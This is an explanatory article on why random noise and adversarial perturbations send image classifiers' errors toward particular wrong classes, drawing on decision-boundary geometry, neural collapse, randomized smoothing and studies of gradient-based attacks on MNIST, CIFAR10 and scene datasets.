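# Why noise pushes a classifier toward particular wrong classes, and how to detect it

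## Classifiers, hidden activations and the idea of a preferred wrong class

An image classifier is a program that takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list. Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are stacks of layers that each turn one list of numbers into another. Training adjusts a network's internal settings until it labels a large set of examples correctly. These networks make mistakes when something disturbs the picture, such as grain from a cheap camera sensor or a pattern computed by an attacker. The mistakes are often lopsided. In a network with ten classes, nine wrong labels are possible for each picture, but under noise two or three of them can account for most of the errors. Part of the explanation is geometric, and the geometry is easiest to see at the last layer.

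### How the last layer picks a class

Write x for the input. All the layers before the last one together turn x into a list of p numbers, h(x), the activation vector. It helps to think of h as a point in a space with p dimensions, the activation space of that layer. (Every hidden layer has an activation space of its own.) For each class c the final layer holds a weight vector w_c and a single number b_c, the bias, and it computes

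z_c = w_c·h + b_c.

The product w_c·h is large when h is long and points the same way as w_c. The result z_c is the logit of class c, and the network returns the class with the highest logit. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) describes classifiers in these terms, and its account of the last layer is used as a baseline below.

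Classes i and j tie where z_i = z_j, or equivalently where (w_j − w_i)·h + (b_j − b_i) = 0. If two points h and h′ both satisfy this equation, subtracting one equation from the other cancels the biases and leaves (w_j − w_i)·(h − h′) = 0. The boundary is therefore flat and perpendicular to w_j − w_i. Moving h along w_j − w_i is the shortest way from i to j, while moving it any distance at right angles to w_j − w_i leaves z_j − z_i unchanged.

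The distance from h to that boundary is the margin divided by the length of the difference vector, (z_i − z_j)/‖w_j − w_i‖. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) derives this formula for a classifier with one linear layer. The region where such a classifier returns class i is a polyhedron whose faces are boundaries with other classes, and the smallest perturbation that changes the label is the perpendicular step to the nearest face. The formula also holds for the last layer of a deep network, because that layer is linear in h.

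The class with the second-highest logit is not always the one with the nearest decision boundary. Suppose the logit for "cat" is 3 higher than the logit for "dog" and 4 higher than the logit for "truck". If w_dog − w_cat has length 1 and w_truck − w_cat has length 2, then the dog boundary is 3 units away and the truck boundary is only 2 units away.

The boundaries are curved in the network's input space, so the formula is only approximate there. The DeepFool algorithm replaces the network near the current point with a linear approximation, steps to the nearest boundary of that approximation, and repeats until the label changes. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that this greedy procedure may not find the smallest perturbation that changes the label, though the perturbations it found in their tests were very small.

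### Kinds of noise, and where it enters

Random noise is drawn independently of the network. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) models it as a draw from a sphere of fixed radius, with every direction equally likely, which is one form of isotropic noise. The paper contrasts this noise with the smallest perturbation that flips the label. It covers only two-class problems, so it doesn't address whether noise favors one wrong class over another, which can happen only with three or more classes.

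An untargeted attack is a perturbation computed from the network to cause any error. The fast gradient sign method is a simple example. It moves each pixel up or down by the same small amount θ to raise the network's loss (the number that training tries to make small). A targeted attack aims for a chosen wrong class, and the same method then moves the pixels to lower the loss for that class. Sometimes only one kind of error matters to a defender. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives the example of malware detection, where classifying a malicious program as benign is a serious failure but the reverse may be uninteresting.

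Targeted attacks need larger perturbations, since the chosen class has to outscore every other class as well as the original one, but it is less clear how much larger. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples in Deep Learning*, used the one-step method to try to push one picture of a handwritten 1 toward each of the other digits. They reached 8 at θ = 0.1, 7 at 0.15, and 2 and 3 at 0.3, but never reached 0, 4, 5, 6 or 9, even at 0.4. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, used a stronger attack that looks for the smallest successful perturbation. They found that the extra perturbation needed to reach a chosen class is modest and shrinks as image resolution grows. They also proved that this extra amount, relative to the size of an untargeted perturbation, approaches zero as the number of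 pixels grows. The proof assumes that each class keeps a minimum share of the input space and that no class has its images too densely concentrated in one region, but their measurements suggest that real image classes violate the second assumption.

This finding may look like bad news for the idea of a preferred class, but I don't think a small average gap settles anything.

 An untargeted attack ends in whichever class is cheapest, and one class can be cheapest by a hair on picture after picture.

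A universal perturbation is a single fixed pattern that causes errors on most inputs when added to them. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) require that the pattern v be no larger than a set limit and that adding it change the label of at least a set share of natural images. Once v is computed, the attacker can add it to any image without the new computation that an ordinary attack needs for each one. Such patterns tend to move images to a few dominant labels, although the computation doesn't specify those labels.

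It also matters where the noise enters. Noise δ added to the picture passes through every layer and reaches the last one as a shift Δh = h(x + δ) − h(x). The layers stretch some directions and shrink others, so noise that was equally strong in every direction at the input will generally be stronger in some directions than others when it reaches h. An experimenter can instead add noise directly to h. This is a cleaner test of the geometry around h, but there may be no picture that would produce the disturbed activation. The sizes of the two kinds of noise are also not comparable, because input noise is measured in units of pixel brightness and activation noise in the layer's own units.

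### Preferred targets

If errors were spread evenly over the C − 1 wrong classes, each class would receive 1/(C − 1) of them, or 11.1% for ten classes. A preferred target is a wrong class that receives more than this share.

A source-specific target is a wrong class that depends on the image's true class. For example, a classifier might label noisy images of cats as dogs and noisy images of trucks as cars. A common target is a wrong class to which the classifier assigns noisy inputs from most classes. A plant-identification app with a common target might label nearly every grainy photograph "moss", whether it shows a rose, a fern or an oak.

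Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues give matching definitions for attacks. They define the risk for a pair i→j as the probability that a picture of class i has an altered version within distance ε that the network labels j. The risk for a target j is the average of this over all other source classes, weighted equally so that their frequencies don't make j look like a preferred target. Unlike shares of errors, these risks don't have to add up to 100%. They can all be high at once, because one picture can have altered versions within ε for every wrong class.

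One experiment by Wei and colleagues shows both forms of preference. They ran the untargeted one-step attack at θ = 0.2 on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and counted how many pictures of each digit the classifier assigned to each class. The percentages below are of all pictures of the digit, including those still classified correctly.

| True digit | Most frequent wrong label | Next most frequent |
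|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 (69.1%) | 8 (8.2%) |
| 1 | 8 (52.4%) | 2 (12.3%) |
| 2 | 5 (34.1%) | 8 (20.8%) |
| 3 | 5 (27.2%) | 2 (19.2%) |
| 4 | 8 (57.1%) | 2 (11.0%) |
| 5 | 8 (34.1%) | 2 (14.2%) |
| 6 | 8 (30.7%) | 2 (21.7%) |
| 7 | 8 (38.5%) | 2 (31.4%) |
| 8 | 5 (38.0%) | 2 (20.1%) |
| 9 | 2 (33.6%) | 7 (21.0%) |

For nine of the ten digits, the most common wrong label is 5 or 8. With each source digit weighted equally, 8 accounts for about 30% of all errors, 5 for about 24%, and 6 for little more than 1%, where an even spread would give each label 10%. The wrong label also depends heavily on the source digit. For example, 0 is misclassified as 5 in 69.1% of cases, but 7 is misclassified as 5 in only 1.8%.

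The exact figures deserve little weight because they come from one small task and a crude attack. The wrong class can also change with the strength of the noise. One picture of a 1 was classified as a 7 at θ = 0.1 and as an 8 at θ = 0.2.

### A weak model and an attacked input

Detecting a vulnerability in a network means finding which wrong classes lie close to which inputs, whereas detecting an attack means checking whether someone has tampered with a particular picture. Finding a vulnerability doesn't require an attacked picture, because the weakness exists before anyone exploits it.

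In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues define a classifier's robustness at one input as the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label. For the classifier as a whole, they divide that size by the size of the input and average over the data. The average is useful for ranking networks, but it doesn't show which wrong classes the errors go to. Two networks can have the same average robustness even if one scatters its errors over every class and the other sends them all to a single class. Finding a preferred target requires a separate measurement for each wrong class, or for each pair of source and target classes if the preferred target depends on the source.

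### The symmetric case

To call a preference a sign of something, one needs to know what a network without any preference looks like. Neural collapse supplies a candidate. Papyan and colleagues trained 480 networks, of three architectures, on seven image datasets, and kept training after the networks had stopped making errors on the training examples. Four things happened together at the last layer:

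- The activations of each class shrank toward their average, the class mean.
- The class means, measured from the overall mean, approached equal lengths and equal angles to one another.
- The class weight vectors lined up with the class means, up to a common scale.
- The network's choice approached a simple rule: pick the class with the nearest mean.

The C centred class means add up to zero, and because they are equally long, they still do when each is scaled to length 1. The squared length of the scaled sum is C + C(C − 1) cos θ, where θ is the angle between any two means. The first term comes from each vector's dot product with itself, and the second from the dot products between different vectors. Setting the total to zero gives cos θ = −1/(C − 1), or about −0.11 for ten classes. The means are therefore the corners of a regular simplex, which is an equilateral triangle for three classes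 and a regular tetrahedron for four.

An input exactly at its class mean, at distance r from the overall mean, is equally far from every rival mean. Its margins over the rivals are all equal, and the difference vectors w_j − w_i all have the same length, so each boundary is at distance r√(C/(2(C − 1))), which is about 0.75r for ten classes. If isotropic noise is added to h there, each wrong class gets an equal share of the errors, because swapping any two rivals leaves the geometry unchanged. Papyan and colleagues also conclude that no two classes are more prone to confusion than any other two.

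Real networks only approach this layout. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (2024), a paper on removing weaknesses planted during training, stresses that collapse is gradual and begins before training error reaches zero. Papyan and colleagues also trimmed some datasets so that every class had the same number of training examples. A perfect simplex is possible only if the number of classes is at most the number of dimensions plus one (*Linguistic Collapse*, 2024). Some ordinary networks don't meet this condition. For example, ResNet-18, an image classifier that Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues discuss in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026), has 1,000 classes but only 512 dimensions.

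The baseline is also limited because it describes clean inputs at the last layer, and symmetry there does not make the mapping from the picture to that layer symmetric. Su, Zhang and Tsilivis (2023) found in *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness* that small attacks on the input destroy the simplex in ordinarily trained networks, and that perturbed examples "leap" from one corner to another. In networks trained to resist attacks, clean and perturbed inputs formed aligned simplices. We should therefore expect errors to spread evenly when isotropic noise is added to a collapsed last layer, but we have much less reason to expect this when noise is added to the picture.

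A preference for one wrong class signals a departure from this layout, which has several possible causes. Two class means may be closer together than the rest, or one class may have an unusually long weight vector or a high bias. The layer may have too few dimensions for its classes, or earlier layers may amplify noise in some directions. The input may lie away from its class mean, toward another class; Papyan and colleagues' ResNet still mislabelled about a tenth of the test pictures in CIFAR10, a ten-class set of small photographs, after training. The noise itself may also be biased toward one direction, as any computed attack is. A table of errors alone isn't enough to tell these causes apart, so any of them could explain the attraction of 8 in the digit experiment.

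## How random noise selects a wrong class

Errors caused by random noise can favor one wrong class over another, even though the noise has no target class. The reasons are easiest to see when the noise enters at the last hidden layer, where one formula gives the chance of crossing each boundary.

### The chance of crossing a boundary

Suppose the network returns class i, with a margin m = z_i − z_j over class j, and write n = w_j − w_i for the difference between the two class weight vectors. Adding noise δ to the activation h changes the gap between the two logits only through n·δ:

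z_j − z_i = −m + n·δ.

Class j overtakes class i when n·δ exceeds m. Now let δ be Gaussian noise with mean zero and covariance matrix S, a square table of numbers that gives the variance of the noise along each axis and the correlations between axes. A weighted sum of jointly Gaussian variables is itself Gaussian, so n·δ is a single Gaussian number with mean zero and variance n·S n. Therefore

P(j overtakes i) = Φ(−m / √(n·S n)),

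where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below t. For isotropic noise with standard deviation σ, the variance n·S n is σ²‖n‖², and the formula reduces to Φ(−d/σ), where d = m/‖n‖ is the distance to the boundary.

Suppose the last layer has two dimensions, x and y, and three classes with logits z_A = 0, z_B = x − 2 and z_C = 3y − 9. An input whose activation is at the origin has logits 0, −2 and −9, so the network returns A. The margin over B is 2 and w_B − w_A has length 1, so the B boundary is 2/1 = 2 units away. The margin over C is 9, but w_C − w_A has length 3, so the C boundary is 9/3 = 3 units away.

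With isotropic noise of standard deviation 1, the activation crosses the B boundary with probability Φ(−2) = 2.3% and the C boundary with probability Φ(−3) = 0.13%, so B is about 17 times as likely. If we halve the standard deviation, the probabilities drop to about 0.003% and 0.0000001%, so errors are much rarer, but B is now roughly 32,000 times as likely as C. The probability of crossing a boundary at distance d falls off roughly as exp(−d²/2σ²), so the ratio between the two probabilities grows roughly as exp((d_C² − d_B²)/2σ²). As σ shrinks, nearly all errors eventually go to the class with the nearest boundary, even if it is only slightly nearer than the others.

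Errors caused by weak isotropic noise therefore tend to cross the nearest boundary. This tendency is strongest where errors are hardest to observe. At σ = 0.5, an experimenter would need about 30,000 noisy copies of this input to expect one error.

Crossing a boundary with A isn't quite the same as winning, because noise can lift both B and C above A, and then the higher of the two wins. This table gives the probability that each class ends up with the highest logit:

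| Standard deviation of the noise | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in both directions | 97.6% | 2.3% | 0.1% |
| 1 along x, 3 along y | 82.2% | 1.9% | 15.8% |
| 3 in both directions | 62.9% | 22.3% | 14.8% |
| 6 in both directions | 43.6% | 28.2% | 28.2% |
| Equal in both directions, growing without limit | 25.0% | 30.1% | 44.9% |

### When the nearest class is not the preferred one

In the second row of the table, the noise is stronger in one direction, and S has variances 1 and 9 on its diagonal. The crossing probability for B is still 2.3%. For C, n·S n is 3² × 9 = 81, so the probability becomes Φ(−9/9) = 15.9%. The C boundary is still farther away in plain distance, but it is only one standard deviation of the noise away, while the B boundary is two. Noise added to a picture usually reaches the last layer in this uneven form (a later section explains how).

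Isotropic noise can also favor C if it is strong enough. If the noise is σg, where g is a standard Gaussian vector, the logit of class c is w_c·h + b_c + σ w_c·g. As σ grows, the first two terms stay fixed while the third keeps growing, so the prediction eventually depends only on the values of w_c·g. The original activation h, the biases, and the distances to the boundaries no longer affect it.

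In the example, the winner then depends only on the direction of the noise. A wins when x and y are both negative, which is a quarter of the circle. B wins when x is positive and larger than 3y, a sector of 108.4° or 30.1%. C gets the remaining 161.6°, or 44.9%. C leads B because its weight vector is longer. If C's logit were y − 3, its boundary with A would be in the same place, but B and C would get 37.5% each. C overtakes B at a standard deviation of about 6, so measurements at σ = 1 and at σ = 10 would give different preferred targets for the same input.

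### Predictions that fall back to a constant

In trained networks, strong noise in the image often makes activations smaller, whereas the calculation for unlimited noise assumes that stronger noise makes them larger.

In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) trained image and text models on eight datasets with three different loss functions. They tested the models on inputs that differed from the training data, such as corrupted photographs, sketches, and product reviews by new users. For each test set, they trained a simple classifier to tell its examples from the training examples, and used that classifier's average confidence to score how unfamiliar the test set was. The score is 0.5 when the two sets are indistinguishable and 1 when the classifier separates them perfectly.

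They compared this score with how far the model's predictions were from the best constant answer, the single answer that gives the lowest average training loss when the model ignores its input. The more unfamiliar the data, the closer the predictions came to that constant. The trend was fairly consistent across the losses and architectures, and for both images and text.

Three measurements on digit and CIFAR10 networks suggest a mechanism:

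- As the noise or rotation increased, the signal that each of the later layers computed from its input became smaller, and the effect grew with depth.
- A smaller part of the activation lay in the directions to which the layer's weights respond most strongly. This explains the loss of signal, since the weights largely ignore the rest.
- When the signal at a late layer was zero, the biases from there onward produced an output very close to the best constant answer.

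At the last layer, the shift in h caused by strong noise doesn't average out to zero. If the shift has mean μ, the margin m in the crossing formula becomes m − n·μ. When the activation shrinks, h moves toward zero, where the last layer returns its biases. The biases therefore remain under this kind of noise, although they dropped out in the three-class example.

Whether reversion to a constant creates a preferred target depends on the constant. For a classifier trained with cross-entropy (the usual loss, which penalizes a low probability for the correct label), the best constant answer is the share of each label in the training data. With ten equally common classes this is 10% for each, which singles out no class. The network still returns whichever logit is highest, but small leftovers decide which one that is. With unbalanced data the constant leans toward the most common class, which would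 make that class a common target. (A later section describes a formal analysis that found a bias from unbalanced training data.)

A classifier might favor one class even when its training data is balanced. For a simplified two-class network, Kang and colleagues proved that the final bias depends only on the training examples closest to the decision boundary. The bias matches the overall label shares if those examples are a representative mix, but a class that supplies more than its share of them could gain an advantage.

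One of their experiments shows an artificial common target. They trained a CIFAR10 model to predict the reward for each possible answer: +1 for the correct class, −4 for a wrong class, and 0 for declining to answer. Without looking at the picture, the expected reward for naming any class is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−4) = −3.5, so the best constant answer is to decline. As they added more noise to pictures of automobiles, the model declined more often. An ordinary classifier with the same option almost never declined.

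Predictions sometimes move away from the constant instead. This happened to a model that predicts people's ages from photographs when Kang and colleagues added impulse noise, which replaces scattered pixels with extreme values. The activations grew rather than shrank, and the model predicted higher ages. The researchers suspect, but aren't sure, that it had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. If they're right, random noise can also favor an answer by resembling a feature that the network uses as evidence. The same could presumably happen with a class whose objects have a grainy texture. Predictions also moved away from the constant when the researchers attacked a digit classifier with the fast gradient sign method.

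Reversion also seems hard to reconcile with an older result about ReLU networks that *Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) reviews. ReLU units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. Far enough from the data, a network built from these units applies a single linear map plus a constant, and this doesn't change as the distance increases. Its logits can therefore keep growing with distance, and its confidence can become arbitrarily high.

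I think the two findings mostly concern different amounts of noise. A corrupted photograph still has pixel values in the ordinary range, and the theoretical analysis by Kang and colleagues confines inputs to a ball of radius 1. As noise grows without limit, it pushes inputs outside any such range, and the class then depends on the direction of the noise, as in the three-class example.

### Networks that give most noise the same label

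Some networks assign most noise images to one class, even though their training data are close to balanced. Borji and Lin (2019), in *White Noise Analysis of Neural Networks*, trained a small network on MNIST to 99.2% test accuracy and gave it a million images of pure noise. It labeled most of them 8. Class frequencies can't explain this, because the most common digit in MNIST is 1.

Borji and Lin suggest that the network may label most of the noise as 8 because 8 shares a lot of structure with other digits. They also averaged the noise images that received each label and gave the ten averages back to the network. It labeled nine correctly, but it labeled the average for 8 as a 2. This fits the idea that 8 served as a default for noise that didn't resemble any particular digit, though the average for 8 would look fairly featureless anyway because it covers most of the noise.

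They then tested seven networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. This time they used a million noise patterns with faint structure taken from real images. Even the network with the most varied outputs never assigned a pattern to 539 of the classes. Two networks gave all million patterns the same label, leaving 999 classes unused. These figures may well overstate the effect, because the patterns were 32 pixels wide and the networks had trained on pictures 224 pixels wide.

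These results are direct evidence of a common target because they show which label the classifier gives pure noise. But pure noise has no true class, so the results can't show targets that depend on the true class, or which label a moderately noisy 3 would receive.

This kind of preference can exist before training. Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2024), in *Initial Guessing Bias*, passed pictures of dogs and cats through small untrained networks, using many sets of random weights. One design used tanh units, whose outputs range from −1 to 1, and average pooling, which replaces each patch of a layer's output with its mean. These networks usually labeled about half the pictures "dog". The other design used ReLU units and max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each patch. These networks most often labeled either all the pictures "dog" or none of them.

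The theory covers very wide, fully connected networks that receive Gaussian noise as input. For a given set of random weights, the output for each class varies from one input to the next around its own center. Let Δ be the gap between the centers of two outputs and V the variance of their difference across inputs. The first output is larger on a share Φ(Δ/√V) of the inputs, which has the same form as the crossing formula. If Δ is large compared with √V, the network assigns nearly all inputs to one class.

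ReLU units promote such gaps because they never output negative numbers. All inputs therefore produce activations with a positive average, and the next layer's random weights turn that shared average into a different offset for each class. Francazi and colleagues found that adding a constant to the ReLU function can greatly reduce the bias. Max pooling can create and strengthen the bias, and so can the way the input data are rescaled. Adding layers only amplifies a bias that already exists.

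Training has to remove this bias on clean data to reach high accuracy, because a network that puts a share G of a balanced dataset with C classes into one class can't have an accuracy above 1 − (G − 1/C). In the paper's experiments, a stronger initial bias took longer to disappear. These results don't show whether some of the bias remains on noisy inputs, which weren't in the network's training data. Retraining the digit network from several random starts could test this. If the favored digit changed from run to run, the initial weights would be a likely cause, and if it was always 8, the data or the architecture would be.

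### Classes that fail first under noise

Other experiments record how fast accuracy falls for each true class. This shows which classes are easily misclassified under noise, but generally not which wrong classes the classifier predicts instead.

Much of this evidence comes from randomized smoothing, a defense that classifies many noisy copies of a picture and returns the most common label. The defense comes with a guarantee. If the most common label has share p₁ and the runner-up has share p₂, then no perturbation shorter than

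r = (σ/2)[Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)]

can change the result. This is the crossing formula in reverse. With two classes and a flat boundary at distance d, the shares are Φ(d/σ) and Φ(−d/σ), and the formula returns r = d.

Mohapatra, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Cost of Randomized Smoothing*, found that the defense is much more accurate on some classes than on others. They used CIFAR10 networks trained on noise of the same strength as the noise in the vote. At σ = 0.12, the smoothed classifier was right on 67% of cats and 92% of automobiles. At σ = 1.00, it was right on 22% of cats and 68% of ships. At σ = 3.00, its accuracy was about 1% on the worst class and 41% on the best.

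Súkeník, Kuvshinov and Günnemann (2022) found the same trend in their own smoothed CIFAR10 classifiers. The standard deviation of the ten class accuracies rose from 7.6 percentage points at σ = 0.12 to 9.7 at 0.25 and 12.2 at 0.50. On MNIST it stayed below one point, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the task.

Mohapatra and colleagues attribute the imbalance to the shapes of the regions that classes occupy in the input space. Suppose a class's region fits inside a ball of radius R. In d dimensions, noise with standard deviation σ has a length close to σ√d. Once that length is well above R, nearly all noisy copies land outside the ball, even for a picture at its center. They prove that the region disappears from the smoothed classifier when σ exceeds R√(C/d), where C is the number of classes. For CIFAR10, with 3,072 input dimensions and ten classes, this threshold is about 0.057R.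 A region that extends to infinity inside a narrow enough cone shrinks without disappearing. As both kinds of region shrink, the unbounded regions around them expand.

In the three-class example, class A occupies a quarter of the plane, bounded by x = 2 and y = 3. At the origin, a majority vote returns A until σ reaches a value between 10 and 11, where it switches to C.

The imbalance is much larger in networks that never trained on noise. One such CIFAR10 network had class accuracies between 78% and 96% without smoothing. With smoothing at σ = 0.50, its accuracy was 0% on more than three quarters of the classes and 98% on the best one. Training on noise narrows the gap but doesn't close it. Mohapatra and colleagues also trained with more noisy copies of each picture. Using 10 or 25 copies helped a little, but with 50 copies the worst class fell to 0% at σ = 0.50.

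An accuracy of 98% for one class and 0% for most others suggests that noise pushes pictures from many classes toward that one class. A majority vote over noisy copies would produce this pattern even if the class had only a modest lead. In the three-class example with unlimited noise, the classifier assigns 44.9% of the noisy copies to C. That is the largest share, so the vote returns C for every input, and accuracy is 100% for C and 0% for A and B. The accuracies alone don't prove that this happened in CIFAR10, because they don't show which classes the misclassified pictures were assigned to.

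Lin, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Network dynamics-based framework for understanding deep neural networks*, measured tolerance without a vote. They added noise to MNIST training images and recorded the noise level at which a 23-layer network's accuracy on each digit fell to 50%. The digits 0 and 2 tolerated much more noise than 9. They connect this difference with how much more easily a linear classifier can separate 0 and 2 from the other digits than it can separate 9. Tolerance also varied within a class. The network mistook one 2 for a 3 after slight noise but still recognized another 2 under much more.

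This experiment shows that 9 is a fragile source class. It doesn't show that 0 and 2 are robust, because a class can also keep its accuracy if the classifier tends to give noisy inputs that label. Under unlimited noise, nothing of the picture remains, so the accuracy on each class is the share of noise that receives its label. A class-C input in the example would still be "correct" 44.9% of the time. If a class's accuracy levels off well above one divided by the number of classes as the noise grows, this suggests that the class is a common target. At moderate noise, telling robustness apart from this effect requires the full table of true and assigned labels.

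### Networks that train on heavy noise

The digit and photograph networks that fell back to a constant had all trained on clean data. Heavy noise during training has a very different effect. In *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026) replaced each pixel of the training images, with probability p, by random noise. They kept the labels correct and tested on clean images. Even at p = 0.8, accuracy stayed at about 70% or higher on MNIST and on sets of clothing pictures and Japanese characters.

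They then worked out what very wide networks learn when p is close to 1. Let x̄_i be the average clean training image of class i, x̄ the average over all classes, and N the number of training examples. On a clean test image x with d pixels, the logit of class i is approximately a constant shared by all classes, plus a random term, plus a signal proportional to

(1 − p)(N/C) · x·(x̄_i − x̄)/d.

The signal is largest for the class whose average best matches the image. Depth, the type of unit and the details of the noise affect only the constants that multiply this signal. This is because training images of pure noise would all be interchangeable, and when a little signal returns to them, the classes first differ in their averages.

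The paper calls this a nearest-class-mean rule, which is accurate if the class averages are equally long. The nearest average maximizes x·x̄_i − ½‖x̄_i‖², but the network's rule lacks the second term, so a class with an unusually long average gets an advantage.

This advantage matters if the test image is also noisy. Under the rule, the class weight vectors are proportional to x̄_i − x̄ and the biases are equal, so the crossing formula applies directly to the pixels. Weak isotropic noise tends to push the image across the nearest boundary between class averages, while strong noise tends to push it toward classes whose average vectors are long and point away from the others. This prediction follows from the rule, but the paper tests accuracy and logits, not how errors are distributed among classes.

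Those tests support the rule. At p = 0.97, the average logits of real, finite networks agreed almost exactly with the formula on all three datasets, after the researchers fitted two constants per dataset. The match starts to break down below about p = 0.9, where the networks begin to use more than the class averages. Very close to p = 1, the random term dominates and accuracy drops to the 10% expected from guessing.

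## How an attack settles on a wrong class

An untargeted attack has no class chosen in advance, yet the pictures it produces tend to fall in particular wrong classes. An attacker with unlimited computing time could run a separate targeted attack toward every wrong class and keep the result that changed the original picture least. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) describes an untargeted attack as a faster, often less accurate way of doing this. Most practical attacks skip the search and follow the gradient of the network's loss, so the class they reach depends on that gradient.

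### The gradient of the loss

A classifier turns its logits into probabilities with the softmax function, p_c = exp(z_c)/Σ_k exp(z_k). If the correct class is i, the cross-entropy loss is

L = −log p_i = −z_i + log Σ_k exp(z_k).

Its derivative with respect to the logit of a wrong class j is p_j, and its derivative with respect to z_i is p_i − 1. Since z_c = w_c·h + b_c, the logit of class c changes with the activation h at the rate w_c. The gradient of the loss with respect to h is therefore

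∇L = (p_i − 1)w_i + Σ_{j≠i} p_j w_j.

The probabilities add up to 1, so 1 − p_i equals the sum of all the wrong classes' p_j. Substituting this gives

∇L = Σ_{j≠i} p_j (w_j − w_i).

The shortest route from class i to class j is in the direction w_j − w_i, so the gradient is a mixture of the routes to all the wrong classes, each weighted by the network's current probability for that class.

These proportions are usually very unequal, because p_j/p_k = exp(z_j − z_k). If one rival's logit is 3 higher than another's, its route gets about 20 times the weight. In the three-class example from the previous section, B's logit at the origin is 7 higher than C's, so B gets exp(7), or about 1,100, times the weight, and a step along the gradient goes almost straight toward B. A very confident network has tiny p_j, so its gradient is short, but this doesn't protect it from attacks that use only the signs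 of the gradient, because their direction depends on the relative weights.

Many attacks take a series of small steps. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats a small fast gradient sign step and trims the total perturbation back to a set limit each time. When a step raises the logit of the leading wrong class, that class gets more weight in the next step, so a small initial lead tends to grow. The growth is less predictable when a push toward one class also raises the logit of another, which the next section covers. Once the label has changed, the new class holds most of the probability, and further steps mostly push the image deeper into that class.

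### Hard class pairs

Hou, Han and Li (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting*, use a version of this gradient to argue that untargeted attacks are really targeted. Their Lemma 1 keeps only the terms p_j w_j. They drop the term in w_i by assuming that the network gives the correct class a probability of exactly 1, but then every p_j would be 0 and so would the gradient. For a real network, the omitted term is −(1 − p_i)w_i, and its coefficient is as large as the sum of all the p_j. Omitting it gives the wrong direction, because the true gradient points away from class i as well as toward the other classes. Their main conclusion depends only on the weighting by p_j, which is still correct.

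Hou and colleagues call a wrong class "hard" for a picture if its weight vector makes a small angle with the picture's activation. If all the weight vectors have the same length and the biases don't matter, the wrong class with the smallest angle is also the one with the highest logit. They measured the lengths in three CIFAR10 networks, and the longest vector was only 5% to 7% longer than the shortest. If they list the vectors in the dataset's usual class order, the cat vector is the shortest in all three networks, so a long weight vector can't explain why attacks so often turn pictures into cats.

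Under a 20-step PGD attack, an ordinary CIFAR10 network classified over 40% of the dog pictures as cats. If the errors had been spread evenly across the wrong classes, about 11% of them would have gone to cat. A second network, trained with a method called self-paced adversarial training, classified 30.6% of attacked dog pictures as cats. The method trains on attacked pictures and multiplies each wrong class's logit in the loss by the cosine of its angle plus a small constant, so easily confused classes count for more. These factors change as the network learns. Another part of the loss penalizes the network when an attack changes its class probabilities.

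This drop doesn't show that the reweighting weakened the preference for cats. The first network had no adversarial training, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the reweighting from the effect of training on attacked pictures. The percentages are also shares of all dog pictures, not of the misclassified ones. Under this attack, the second network classified between 58% and 60% of all test pictures correctly. If it misclassified dogs at the average rate, it labeled about three quarters of the misclassified dogs as cats. Even if it misclassified 60% of dogs, it would have labeled half of those as cats. Cats may therefore account for a larger share of the errors than before, although there are fewer errors.

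In a separate experiment that better isolates the reweighting, adding it to training on attacked pictures raised a network's accuracy under PGD from 54.58% to 59.56%. This is good evidence that taking confusable classes into account helps against PGD, but it doesn't show which wrong classes the remaining errors fell into. The benefit also depends on the attack. Compared with TRADES, a common adversarial training method, the self-paced network was 6.5 points more accurate under PGD but only 0.8 points more accurate under AutoAttack, a stronger combination of several attacks. Part of the gain may therefore be specific to attacks that follow the cross-entropy gradient.

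### Where attacked pictures end up

If the likely wrong classes dominate the gradient, attacked pictures should often get the label that ranked second on the clean picture. *On the Reversibility of Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Sánchez-Matilla and colleagues, 2022) reports how often this happens in networks that sort photographs into 365 kinds of scene. If the errors were spread evenly, each wrong class would get 0.27% of them. The table shows the share of attacked pictures that were assigned to the second most likely class, and the share assigned to any of the second to fifth most likely.

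| Network | Gradient sign, 2nd class | Gradient sign, 2nd to 5th | DeepFool, 2nd class | DeepFool, 2nd to 5th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 29.90% | 58.24% | 73.40% | 97.14% |
| ResNet-18 | 37.85% | 70.38% | 67.11% | 94.74% |
| ResNet-50 | 41.10% | 73.87% | 65.79% | 92.10% |

All the ResNet-50 shares that Li and colleagues report for DeepFool are multiples of 1/38, which suggests they may come from very few pictures, so these figures need some caution.

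DeepFool probably hits the second class more often because it stops just past the first boundary it crosses. In their own tests, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found that the gradient sign method's perturbations were on average about five times as large as DeepFool's. The farther a perturbation moves a picture, the less reliably the class ranking on the clean picture predicts the final label. DeepFool still missed the second class about a third of the time on ResNet-50. We should expect some misses even from a perfect search, because the class with the second-highest logit doesn't always have the nearest boundary.

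Li and colleagues also tried to infer an attacked picture's original class from its wrong label. They used one set of attacked pictures to learn which original classes each wrong label usually came from, then guessed the classes of other attacked pictures. On MNIST they were right 40.15% of the time, against 11.11% for random guessing. With ResNet-50 and the 365 scenes, they were right 16.30% of the time for the gradient sign method and 18.68% for DeepFool, but only 0.31% for a control attack that aimed at a random class.

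The high success rates mean that many of the targets depend on the original class. If every attacked picture went to the same target, the wrong label would carry no information about the original class.

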